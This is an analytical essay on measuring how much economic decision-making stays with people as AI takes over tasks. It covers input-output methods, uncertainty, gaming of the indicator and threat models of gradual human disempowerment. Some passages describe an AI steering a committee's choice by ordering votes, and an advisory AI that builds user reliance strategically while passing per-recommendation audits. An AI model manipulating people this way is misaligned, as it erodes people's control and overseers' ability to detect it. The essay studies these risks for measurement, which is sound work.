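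The cutoffs are judgment calls that greatly affect the result. IFPRI's later version requires eight of its ten indicators. A similar index for companies might use five tests, such as whether managers catch planted errors and whether the business could run for a week without its AI. In a hypothetical group of ten firms, three pass all five tests, four pass four, and three pass only one. If a firm needs four passes to count as "in control", 70 percent qualify and the index is 0.76. If it needs all five, 30 percent qualify and the index is 0.68.

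In interviews, some women in Ghana said they wanted more say in household decisions but not sole responsibility, in case something went wrong. The index by Malapit and colleagues therefore treats joint decisions as empowering, along with decisions a woman could take part in if she wanted to. By that standard, a grocer who happily leaves the strawberry order to an AI agent, and could take it back tomorrow, is fully in control, though the same grocer gets no credit in the human share.

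Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall object to averaging such opposed ideas in *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* (2018). They imagine a newly married Nepalese couple who want a child. The husband suggests that his wife leave university and stay at home. One could call this empowering, because it spares her from juggling study and childcare, or disempowering, because it leaves her dependent on his income. A score halfway between the two would satisfy neither view. Gram and colleagues advise researchers to state their values, choose one primary measure, and use other measures to test how far the conclusions depend on that choice.

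That advice suits the decision indicator. Delegating to AI also saves people work and makes them dependent, and combining the human share with wages, override rates and reversibility would hide the disagreement in the weights. The agency should keep the human share as its primary measure and publish the other indicators separately. It can still use published cutoffs and show what contributed to the result, as the empowerment index does.

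### Dashboards and planned indices

Several projects already aim to track AI's influence, but most seem to be at an early stage. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard meant to collect indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. An archived copy from May 2026 explains this purpose but shows only "Loading..." where three indicators and a news feed should be. The archive may have failed to capture them, so the copy doesn't show whether the dashboard worked.

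The Gradual Disempowerment Index is more ambitious. The plan is to write concrete questions about loss of control and have experts and skilled forecasters put probabilities on them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and coauthor of the gradual disempowerment paper, described the index to 80,000 Hours in August 2025 as the work of "Deger, Jan, some other people", presumably his coauthors Deger Turan and Jan Kulveit. Turan is the chief executive of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*.

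Metaculus already runs an index of this kind on threats to American democracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* explains that the index rises when forecasters raise their probabilities on questions such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. Anyone can see the questions and how they fit together. The set of questions can change, though. The article counts 153, and Metaculus listed 40 in July 2026. Dropping questions can move such an index even if every forecast stays the same.

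The Gradual Disempowerment Index was not among the three indexes on that July list. It may exist elsewhere or still be in preparation. Duvenaud had warned that the questions would be hard to write because many plausible signs are ambiguous. A sharp fall in sexually transmitted disease, for example, could mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality or that public health had improved.

AHA Labs, a small research project, plans to score the risk of three kinds of loss: people can't follow decisions, can't make them without AI, or make decisions that have no effect. According to its *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make*, the score will combine how badly AI models behave and how often people give up control in each type of task. The project has scheduled prototype monitoring tools for late 2026, and its page reports no results.

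Measurements exist for individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed many real conversations with AI assistants and found people treating the AI as an authority and apparently using its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the paper could not establish why. These conversations are about people's own lives, so they provide little evidence about who sets freight prices.

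### How wide the range should be

The 62.5 percent figure for groceries comes from treating every input as exact. Suppose the human share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4 in digital services and from 0.3 to 0.7 in logistics, while the grocers' 0.9 is certain.

- Lowest: (0 + 0.6 + 3.6) / 8 = 52.5 percent
- Highest: (0.8 + 1.4 + 3.6) / 8 = 72.5 percent

This is the worst case, in which both errors go the same way. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (Byambadash, Lkhagvasuren and Rentsen, 2026) lists the methods researchers have used to study errors in input-output data. Interval arithmetic gives worst-case ranges like this one. Monte Carlo simulation draws random values for the uncertain inputs thousands of times and measures the spread of results. If the two ranges are 95 percent margins and the errors are independent, their 5-point contributions combine to √(5² + 5²), or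 about 7 points, and the range narrows to roughly 55 to 70 percent.

The errors in the two industries' figures are probably not independent. If the same AI model labels the logs in both industries and tends to record human involvement where there was none, both figures will be too high. The agency should publish the wider range until separate audits have checked each industry.

The agency can handle missing data in the same way, by trying 0 and 100 percent for every industry it hasn't measured. If it had surveyed only the grocers, it could say that the groceries figure was between 45 and 95 percent. Measuring logistics as well would narrow this to between 57.5 and 82.5 percent. The width of the range is the fraction of decisions made in unmeasured industries, so the agency can narrow it most by next surveying the unmeasured industry that makes the most decisions.

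Errors in w, the number of weighted decisions per dollar, are easier to overlook. If digital services make 30 decisions per dollar instead of 10, they contribute 6 decisions to a dollar of groceries, of which 1.2 are human. The groceries figure falls to 5.8 / 12, or 48.3 percent. Nobody has to behave differently for this to happen. One statistician might count a batch of price changes as a single decision, and another might count each price. (If software really did add those four decisions and people added none, the figure would be 5 / 12, or 41.7 percent.)

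| Change in one input | Groceries figure |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Digital services make 30 decisions per dollar, not 10 | 48.3% |
| Logistics firms make 12 decisions per dollar, not 4 | 58.3% |
| Grocers spend 60 cents per dollar on logistics, not 50 | 60.9% |

Tripling w matters less in logistics because its human share is closer to the groceries average. For a small error, the effect on S is approximately

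(industry's fraction of the decisions) × (h − S) × (percentage error in w)

A 10 percent error in the w of digital services therefore moves the groceries figure by about one point. The last row suggests that errors in the input-output table matter less, since a 20 percent error in its largest entry moves the result by less than two points.

Disagreement about definitions can matter more than any of this. In the food store survey, the human share was 41 percent with audited approvals and 70 percent with every approval counted as human. A statistical margin of error doesn't capture that gap, so the agency should publish the result under each definition, with a separate range for each.

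### Merged industries and broken series

If the invented table merged digital services and logistics into one industry, the groceries figure would fall only slightly, from 62.5 to 60.4 percent. But the table would show 32.5 percent for both digital services and logistics, when the true figures are 20 and 40 percent.

Owen, Killian and Hoekstra describe in *The UK's hidden carbon footprint* how merging industries can distort a footprint estimate. The UK model has separate industries for mining coal, oil, metal ore and other minerals, while FIGARO, the EU's international table, has only one for all mining and quarrying. Using FIGARO unaltered made the UK's material footprint, the weight of raw materials behind its consumption, much too high. Splitting the mining industry into four corrected the estimate. The merged industry caused less error in the carbon footprint, so a table that works for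 one footprint may fail for another. When measuring decisions, the agency could start by splitting the OECD industry that combines software publishers with newspapers and film studios.

Long series also break when sources or classifications change. *UK and England's Carbon Footprint Summary of Methods 2026* (2026) explains that some of the older data use different industry categories, which researchers have to convert. It describes the estimates for 1990 and 1991 as the least accurate. Even estimates for distant years change between releases. The 2025 release put the 2007 peak at 977 million tonnes, and the 2026 release put it at 984 million.

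The UK team had to replace its source of trade data because the old one's figures for the pandemic years were projected from earlier trends and missed the fall in emissions in 2020. To avoid an artificial jump in the series, the team switched sources at the 2015 data point, where the two gave similar results. A year after making this change, when the new source had improved, the team moved the switch point back to 2010.

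A decision series will probably face a harder break when industries are reclassified. If AI services become their own industry, companies will move there from logistics and software all at once, and the human shares of the old industries could jump without anyone changing how they work. The agency should calculate at least one year under both classifications and publish the difference. It should also announce the change in advance, because an unexplained revision to a politically sensitive number looks like tampering. *UK greenhouse gas emissions statistics* (2026) described planned changes three weeks before the figures came out.

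### Splitting a change into its parts

Suppose three things happen in the invented economy between one year and the next.

1. People stop making decisions in digital services and make only 10 percent of those in logistics.
2. Logistics firms spend 30 cents per dollar of output on digital services, up from 20.
3. A household that used to spend everything on groceries moves a tenth of its budget to digital services.

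The human share of the decisions behind the household's purchases falls from 62.5 to 39.5 percent. When the changes are applied one at a time, the amount each contributes to the fall depends on the order. The new supply chain accounts for 2.8 percentage points if it comes just after the drop in human decisions, and 1.9 if it comes just after the shift in spending.

Gan (2026), in *Whose Households?*, solves the same problem for a study of whose spending supports service industries in 76 economies. The solution is the Shapley value again, this time averaging the effect of each change over every possible order. Applied to the household, it gives:

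| Source of the change | Points |
|---|---|
| Fewer human decisions within industries | −15.4 |
| Changed supply chain | −2.3 |
| Changed spending | −5.2 |
| Total (parts differ because of rounding) | −23.0 |

About a third of the fall comes from what the logistics firms and the household bought, not from people handing over decisions inside an industry.

Splits like this can challenge the usual explanation for a trend. Gan attributes a median of 73 percent of the growth in services' share of the economy to what businesses buy and to the mix of industries behind investment and exports, whereas economists usually attribute the growth to richer households buying more services. Gan stresses that the split is an accounting exercise and doesn't identify causes. It can also pick up changes in classification alone. When a manufacturer turns its accounting office into a separate company, services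 appear to grow although the same people do the same work.

Outsourcing can also cause double counting. If grocers hand their ordering to an outside firm, their purchases of services go up and their own w goes down. A calculation that combined the new purchases with the old w would count those orders twice. The agency should therefore change purchases and w together. Gan did this with linked figures after finding that 90 percent of comparable mixtures of years produced industries with impossible figures.

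Price changes can also distort the indicator. Suppose the price of software halves, and logistics firms and grocers use as much of it as before. The table will show them spending half as much on digital services. If the agency still uses the old w, it will count half as many of that industry's decisions, and the groceries figure will rise from 62.5 to 68.6 percent. Gan's results suggest that this problem arises in practice. Between 1995 and 2018, services' share of China's economy rose by 11.9 percentage points at current prices but fell by 6.2 points after adjustment for price changes.

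### Approvals that nobody reads

Companies have little reason to manipulate the indicator if it stays an obscure statistic. They would have more reason if a law required a minimum human share, or if supermarkets advertised theirs. Duvenaud expects the measures people care about most to be "exactly the things that are going to be hacked". One example from the interview is a target for the share of GDP that goes to humans, which would reward hybrids of humans and AI for getting themselves classified as human.

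The cheapest way to inflate the indicator is to add approvals. A worker who earns $20 an hour and approves 400 recommendations an hour costs five cents per approval. If digital services and logistics firms put every machine decision through such a worker, and the agency counted each click as a human decision, the groceries figure would rise from 62.5 to 95 percent. If the agency credited only the approvals that audits found to be genuine, say 5 percent of them, the figure would rise to 64.1 percent. Approvals in firms that refuse an audit should therefore get no credit.

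Companies would then try to pass the audits. A firm could run a second AI that finds planted errors and highlights them for the reviewer, who would catch nearly all of them without exercising any judgment. Auditors would therefore have to see the reviewer's screen as well as the result. They should also check whether the bad order was stopped. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also recommends planting errors, but a reply points out that oversight can fail even when someone spots the problem, because the organization responds slowly or fears liability.

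Standing rules offer another loophole, since people get credit for a rule if someone has reviewed it within the past year. A manager could sign off on 10,000 rules in an afternoon. The agency could sample a few and ask the manager what each one does and when it last changed. Payroll data would also help, because if a company reports ten times as many approvals with no more hours of review, the extra approvals probably don't reflect more human judgment.

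The form of the indicator gives some protection against gaming. Because choices are weighted by the money at stake, a firm gains nothing by having its staff make hundreds of trivial ones. A continuous share also avoids the uneven incentives that a pass mark creates. If the law required 50 percent, a firm at 48 percent would have a strong reason to find two more points, while a firm at 20 percent might not try.

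Publishing only industry averages further weakens the incentive to misreport. A company with 2 percent of its industry's decision weight could inflate its own human share by 50 points and move the published figure by only one point. The agency would have to keep individual returns confidential, even from regulators, because companies that expected their answers to be used in court would have lawyers write them. Regulators who wanted to punish rubber-stamping could not use the returns, but they could run their own inspections.

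## Judging whether the indicator would detect disempowerment

The human share could be misleading even if nobody has gamed it. It could give a false alarm by falling while people keep all the influence they want, or miss disempowerment by holding steady while they lose that influence. Disempowerment here means that people can no longer change what an industry does, even if they want to.

False alarms are a bigger problem when real losses of control are rare. Suppose people have lost control of 10 industries out of 100, and the agency investigates whenever an industry's human share falls by 20 points. If that happens in 8 of the 10 and also in 27 of the other 90, only 8 of the 35 investigations, or 23 percent, will find a real loss. An agency could accept that rate when deciding where to investigate, but not when announcing that people are losing control of the economy.

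### Delegating and getting more

Some people gain influence by handing decisions to AI. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the loss of human agency at RAND, an American research organization, reports feeling more capable in many ways because of AI, which makes it possible to write apps and build simulations (RAND, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, 2026). *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics can't distinguish this kind of use from harmful use. For example, people might lose nothing important if everyone used AI to write all their code.

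Suppose a shopkeeper used to make all 10 decisions about a simple website. The shopkeeper now makes 20 decisions about an ordering app, and an AI agent makes the other 60, about how to build it. The human share drops from 100 to 25 percent, although the shopkeeper makes twice as many decisions as before and gets a better product.

A better human share would fix most of this. The amount printed beside the share would already show the rise from 10 to 20. If the agency also weighted decisions by what it would cost to reverse them, the shopkeeper's 20 might carry four-fifths of the weight, making the human share 80 percent.

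No weighting will help if people also hand over the important choices and like the results. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the original argument, compares keeping humans in charge of big decisions to leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. It argues that an AI that really shares our aims could increase our effective control by deciding for us. In that world, the indicator would accurately show the human share falling to zero, but it wouldn't show whether people were getting their way.

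Detecting disempowerment requires a separate measure of whether outcomes still follow people's wishes. Suppose a grocery chain tells the ordering agents in 20 randomly chosen stores to raise local growers' share of the fruit budget by 20 percentage points, and changes nothing in 20 other stores. If the local share rises by 18 points in the first group and doesn't change in the second, the agents have delivered 90 percent of the increase the managers asked for. When an industry has a low human share but responds this strongly, the low share is probably a false alarm for disempowerment.

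The managers should also predict the results beforehand. *A few quick thoughts* describes an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, so the person can change everything but has almost no control over what happens.

Even a good response today describes the AI as it behaves today. Oberman measures a person's power as the value the person could still secure whatever the AI recommended. In a one-round version, if ε is again the fraction of behavior that follows the advice, then

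guaranteed value = (1 − ε) × (value of the person's own choice) + ε × (value under the worst advice)

Suppose a person's own choices are worth 100 and the worst advice is worth zero. Someone who follows no advice can guarantee 100, while someone who follows 60 percent of it can guarantee only 40. If the advice is worth 120, the second person gets 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 120 = 112, which is better than ignoring it. People who expect the advice to stay good will care about the 112, while those who don't will care about the 40, and this difference seems to explain much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment.

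### Approving what an AI has picked

Misses are more dangerous than false alarms because nobody investigates them. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter reading an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer studying a risk score, and a procurement director looking at a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision, but software has already determined what deserves attention and what comes first.

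RAND calls this agenda control. Boudreaux considers it the subtlest way for people to lose influence, because they never learn about the options the AI left out. An AI can even control the result without leaving out any options. Suppose a five-person committee is choosing between three growers, A, B and C, by voting on two at a time.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
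| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The winner therefore depends on which pair comes first. An AI that schedules the votes and wants grower A can start with B against C. B wins, and then loses to A. Starting with A against B leads to C, and starting with C against A leads to B. Human beings cast every vote, so a simple count gives a human share of 100 percent while the AI picks the grower. (The trick works only if the members vote honestly in the first round without thinking ahead to the second, and if the AI knows their preferences.)

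A better human share could detect much of this. For a random sample of decisions, an auditor could restore the excluded options and shuffle the order. If buyers then chose differently in 30 more cases out of 100 than day-to-day variation would explain, the shortlist determined about 30 percent of the outcomes, and the buyers should lose credit accordingly.

The audit fails if the AI has also shaped what buyers believe about the suppliers, because the restored options will look as bad to them as the AI said they were. Detecting this requires evidence about people's judgment rather than their choices, which Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) sought in 1.5 million conversations. A similar study of purchasing staff would be intrusive, and I suspect few employers would allow it.

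### Choosing when only one option is viable

Competition can take away a choice even when no AI controls the options. Suppose a store with a human buyer earns $2 of profit on every $100 of sales. Ordering stock with AI would save it $3, and its rivals have already adopted AI and cut their prices by that amount. If the store matches their prices and keeps its buyer, it loses $1 where it used to earn $2. The owner can still choose to keep the buyer, but only until the money to cover the losses runs out.

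A choice forced by competition shouldn't strictly count as a decision, because a decision needs real alternatives. But excluding such choices might not change the human share at all. Suppose people make 60 points' worth of an industry's decisions and AI makes 40, and competition then removes the alternatives from half of each. The human share is 30 / 50, which is still 60 percent, even though the amount of human decision-making has halved.

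It would be better to separately measure the fraction of decision weight for which the firm could have taken its second-best option and stayed in business. Accountants could estimate this roughly from profit margins. The fraction would often be low even in industries that hardly use AI, such as groceries, where margins have long been thin, so its trend would matter more than its level.

A similar problem arises in politics. In the interview that Wilbin highlights, the computer scientist David Duvenaud expects competition to constrain any governing party so tightly that it has to disempower the population, whatever it promised. Voters would still choose every government, so counting votes would not reveal the disempowerment.

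### Counting who could decide alone

A different approach is to ask which groups of people and machines can settle a question. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle the outcome if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive.

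In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. As AIs take seats, there are still ten coalitions, but their membership changes.

| Human members | Human share of votes | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
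| 1 | 20% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The human share of votes falls by 20 points at every step, but only the step from three humans to two moves the majority from the humans to the AIs. The two remaining humans hold 40 percent of the votes but can be outvoted on every decision. A national human share that fell gradually from 60 to 40 percent could therefore hide a sudden loss of control on thousands of committees.

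Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics, and the committee shows why one would want all of them.

- **The distribution of decisive coalitions** describes which groups can settle which questions. It would reveal, for example, that the same trio can decide both budgets and hiring.
- **Minimal coalition size** is three on this committee. It would drop to one if the members let an AI chair settle everything alone, even if all four humans kept their seats.
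- **The composition of minimal coalitions** is what the table shows. It picks up the step from three humans to two, which the size misses.

They also describe three ways for people to lose influence. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which people leave the deciding group. If one of the committee's three humans retires and nobody takes the seat, two humans and two AIs remain, and the humans can't reach the three-vote majority alone. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AIs join the group. If two AIs join the original three humans and two AIs, a majority becomes four votes, which the three humans can't reach alone. The third is agenda control, which the metrics can miss. If five humans choose a grower in an order set by an AI, all ten possible trios are human, and the group gets a perfect score unless the analyst counts the scheduler as a member.

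In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Watching for this state is useful, but it doesn't correspond exactly to the loss of human influence. Five AIs voting by majority have ten minimal coalitions, so they don't meet this definition even though no human has a say. Three human oligarchs whose joint consent settled everything would meet it. The indicator therefore also has to include who belongs to the minimal coalitions.

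Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, armed forces and critical infrastructure. The wording of such a rule would matter a lot. Suppose the committee has two humans and three AIs, and a new rule requires every winning majority to include at least one human. The two humans can now block any decision by voting together, but they still can't pass one without an AI's vote.

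I think coalitions would be a better measure than the human share for a board or a grid operator with written voting rules, but they can't be added up across an economy. Even a 21-member board deciding by majority has 352,716 minimal coalitions, and a market has no voting rule to start from. Nobody can say which groups of farmers, shippers and shoppers are decisive for the price of strawberries. The practical approach would be to use the human share to find industries where decisions are moving to machines, and then examine the coalitions at the few points that everything else in those industries depends on.

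### Whether ownership keeps people in charge

All of this assumes that it matters who makes the decisions. Many people think it matters more who owns the companies and who buys the products.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest version of the objection. If AIs do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. Owners don't need to understand the economy, because AIs can invest for them. As long as people have the money, companies have to make what people want. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses a similar world around 2100, in which AIs do basically all the work and humans live on income from the land and corporations they own.

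The essay concedes that only a small fraction of humans would own much of this capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses the same problem, noting that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in xAI while Americans can't do so through an ordinary retirement account. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 opened up one such company, but only to people with savings to invest.

The objection also depends on households' choices about what to buy, which the embodied human share leaves out. The measure covers only what happens inside industries, before the final purchase. If AI shopping agents picked half of a family's groceries, S would not change. Anyone who believes that consumers steer the economy should also want to measure the human share of final purchases, and should worry if it fell.

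Duvenaud doubts that ownership is enough to prevent disempowerment, and gives two historical examples in the 80,000 Hours interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth and, as Duvenaud understands it, ended up slightly poorer. The monarchy went from owning everything to a ceremonial role. Duvenaud argues that people would be in a similar position if they nominally owned a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's but produced and decided nothing, and that others might stop respecting their property rights. Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument and allows that humans might go on collecting a small rent forever. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues more firmly that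 in a competitive AI economy humans would not stay in charge by default, even if they owned everything at the start.

The aristocrats are a weaker example than they seem, at least financially. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses the estates that hereditary peers left at death and finds that the decline began only after the First World War. According to The Conversation, the average estate in today's money was more than £20 million in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. These figures leave out wealth held in trusts, so the true averages are higher. The fall was also part of a wider decline among the rich. The records start too late to show what happened during the Industrial Revolution itself, but a class that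 was still this wealthy in 1910 can't have been hurt very badly by it.

So the aristocrats lost power without necessarily ending up worse off. A modern earl has far less say over the country than an ancestor had in 1818, but gets much better dental care. Most other people gained from the change.

But the same record shows why wealth is an unreliable way to detect a loss of power. An analyst who tracked only peers' estates would have missed two such losses. In 1911, when peers were about as rich as they have ever been, Parliament took away the House of Lords' veto over most laws. In 1999, when peers' wealth had moved much of the way from the second low figure to the third, most hereditary peers lost their seats.

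The British monarchy shows how counting approvals can overstate power. Every act of Parliament needs royal assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708, so a statistician who credited every approval would have reported three centuries of undiminished royal power. But the monarchy is a poor model for a loss that nobody notices, because after Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II fled the country in 1688, their successors knew exactly what they were giving up.

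These views lead to different readings of the same number.

| View | If the human share fell to 5 percent | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and consumers stay in charge | Mostly a false alarm | Who owns the firms, and who chooses households' purchases |
| Ownership without decisions wears away | An early warning, while ownership still looks secure | Whether owners can replace those who run the firms |
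| Losing power needn't make people worse off | A real loss, but not evidence of harm | Living standards, and how people rate their own lives |

The middle row seems most plausible to me in the long run, mainly because property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and the state would be delegating its decisions too. The first row may be closer to the truth for the next few years, because shareholders can still dismiss a board and a court will still back them.

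### Whether the warning would come in time

Suppose the human share of decisions is 60 percent in the middle of 2027 and falls by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 40 percent in the middle of 2029. If the agency waited for the annual input-output tables, it would publish the 2029 figure in September 2030, when the actual share was about 28 percent. If it instead combined a quarterly survey with an older table and published after six months, the actual share would be about 35 percent when the public read that it was 40.

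Change can also happen too quickly for an annual series to capture. An annual average would have hidden most of the six-month jump in the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads.

Delay matters more because people may not always be able to take decisions back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that we can leave a gradual problem for later, since we will understand it better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help. Boudreaux gives several reasons why that might be too late: AIs already in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be slow and expensive. Duvenaud adds that a gradual loss may well end in a sudden one, such as a coup, once armed forces are automated and citizens have little contact with the state.

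Skills are the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a grocery chain with 100 buyers automates its ordering in a single year, and its human share drops from 90 to 20 percent. It keeps the buyers for other work, but each year a fifth of those who could still run the ordering by hand leave or forget how. After three years 51 remain, and after four years 41. If the chain needs 50 to run without the software, it loses the ability to go back at some point in the fourth year, even though its human share has stayed at 20 percent since the automation.

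New buyers may not replace them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI agents affect people's incentive to learn. In the model, good decisions draw on both general knowledge shared by a community and knowledge of the particular case. A fruit buyer, for example, needs to know how prices move and what sells in a given neighborhood. If an agent tells the buyer what sells there, the buyer has less reason to learn about either.

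Checking a system once, when it goes into use, won't reveal this kind of dependence. In one of Oberman's worked examples, an AI adviser whose objective is approval acts to build reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. The only difference is the expected length of the session. The adviser can also build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so an auditor who examined each recommendation would find nothing wrong. Oberman shows that limiting the adviser's influence from outside can cap the loss and that resetting its memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither restores what people have already lost.

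A second indicator should therefore measure whether people could still take over. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend this, and they would maintain institutional knowledge and the means of deliberating together as well as expertise. A grocery chain could run a drill in which it switches off the ordering software in ten randomly chosen stores for a week and records how much food the staff waste, how many shelves stand empty, and how long it takes to get back to normal. Some drills should fall in a difficult week, such as one with a storm, because according to the World Economic Forum article, firms in this position run well in familiar conditions but become fragile when conditions change.

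Drills cost money, so most firms would run few of them. Between drills, the agency could watch the trends Boudreaux suggests: how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one system handles. It could get all of these from logs within days. A fall in overrides is ambiguous on its own, but it would be hard to attribute to a harmless cause if it coincided with a failed drill.

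A second check also removes most of the false alarms. In the example of 100 industries, suppose the agency follows each of its 35 alerts with a drill, and the drills confirm 7 of the 8 real losses and clear 24 of the 27 false alarms. The agency would then announce a loss of control in 10 industries and be right about 7.

### A test on past automation

We can test the indicator without waiting for AI. People have handed over whole classes of decisions before, and we know how some of those cases turned out.

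1. The researchers fix the definition of a decision, the weights, and the fall that would trigger an alarm, before they look at any records.
2. They reconstruct the human share for each year, using only information that was available then and adding a realistic publication delay.
3. A separate group, which has not seen those figures, judges when people lost the ability to stop, reverse or redesign the system, if they ever did.
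4. The researchers compare the two sets of dates.

Share trading would be a good first test of the indicator. People on exchange floors once set most prices, and software now sets nearly all of them. The human share of decisions about price and timing must have collapsed, so the indicator would have given a strong warning. But people kept a good deal of control. When US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on May 6, 2010, exchanges canceled the trades at the most extreme prices, and regulators then introduced new rules for halting trading in individual shares. Investors also still chose what to own, or at least which fund to buy. I expect the outside judges would call the warning a false alarm for the market as a whole, but find some real losses of control within it. In August 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because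 its staff could not quickly stop their own software.

Mortgage lending would test a different part of the measure. Loan officers used to judge applicants largely from their files and an interview. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, introduced software that assessed applications automatically. Lenders were already reporting individual applications and their outcomes to the government, so researchers could count refusals as well as loans. They would still have to use lenders' manuals and old case files to find out how often officers overruled the software. They would also have to decide whose influence to measure, because officers who could no longer refuse people on a hunch lost influence, but applicants they disliked may have gained it.

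Hindsight is a problem for the judges, who know that the stock market survived. Duvenaud and several colleagues are training language models only on text written before a cutoff such as 1930, to test forecasting methods on later events. A model with a 1994 cutoff could be used to estimate how likely it seemed that lenders would be able to go back to manual review, using only text from before then.

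We can learn much more about false alarms than about misses from past automation. In every case so far, people outside the automated system could still step in, so there is no past example of a permanent loss to machines that the alarm should have caught. Even the false alarm rate would be uncertain. If the alarm stayed silent in five out of five harmless cases, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 45 percent, because an alarm with that rate would stay silent in all five about one time in twenty. The researchers would need dozens of cases, including small ones such as elevator dispatching and airline seat pricing, and they could look for misses only in local failures like Knight Capital's. Much of the older software also followed rules that people had written line by line, so an alarm that worked on it might not work on agents that set their own intermediate goals.
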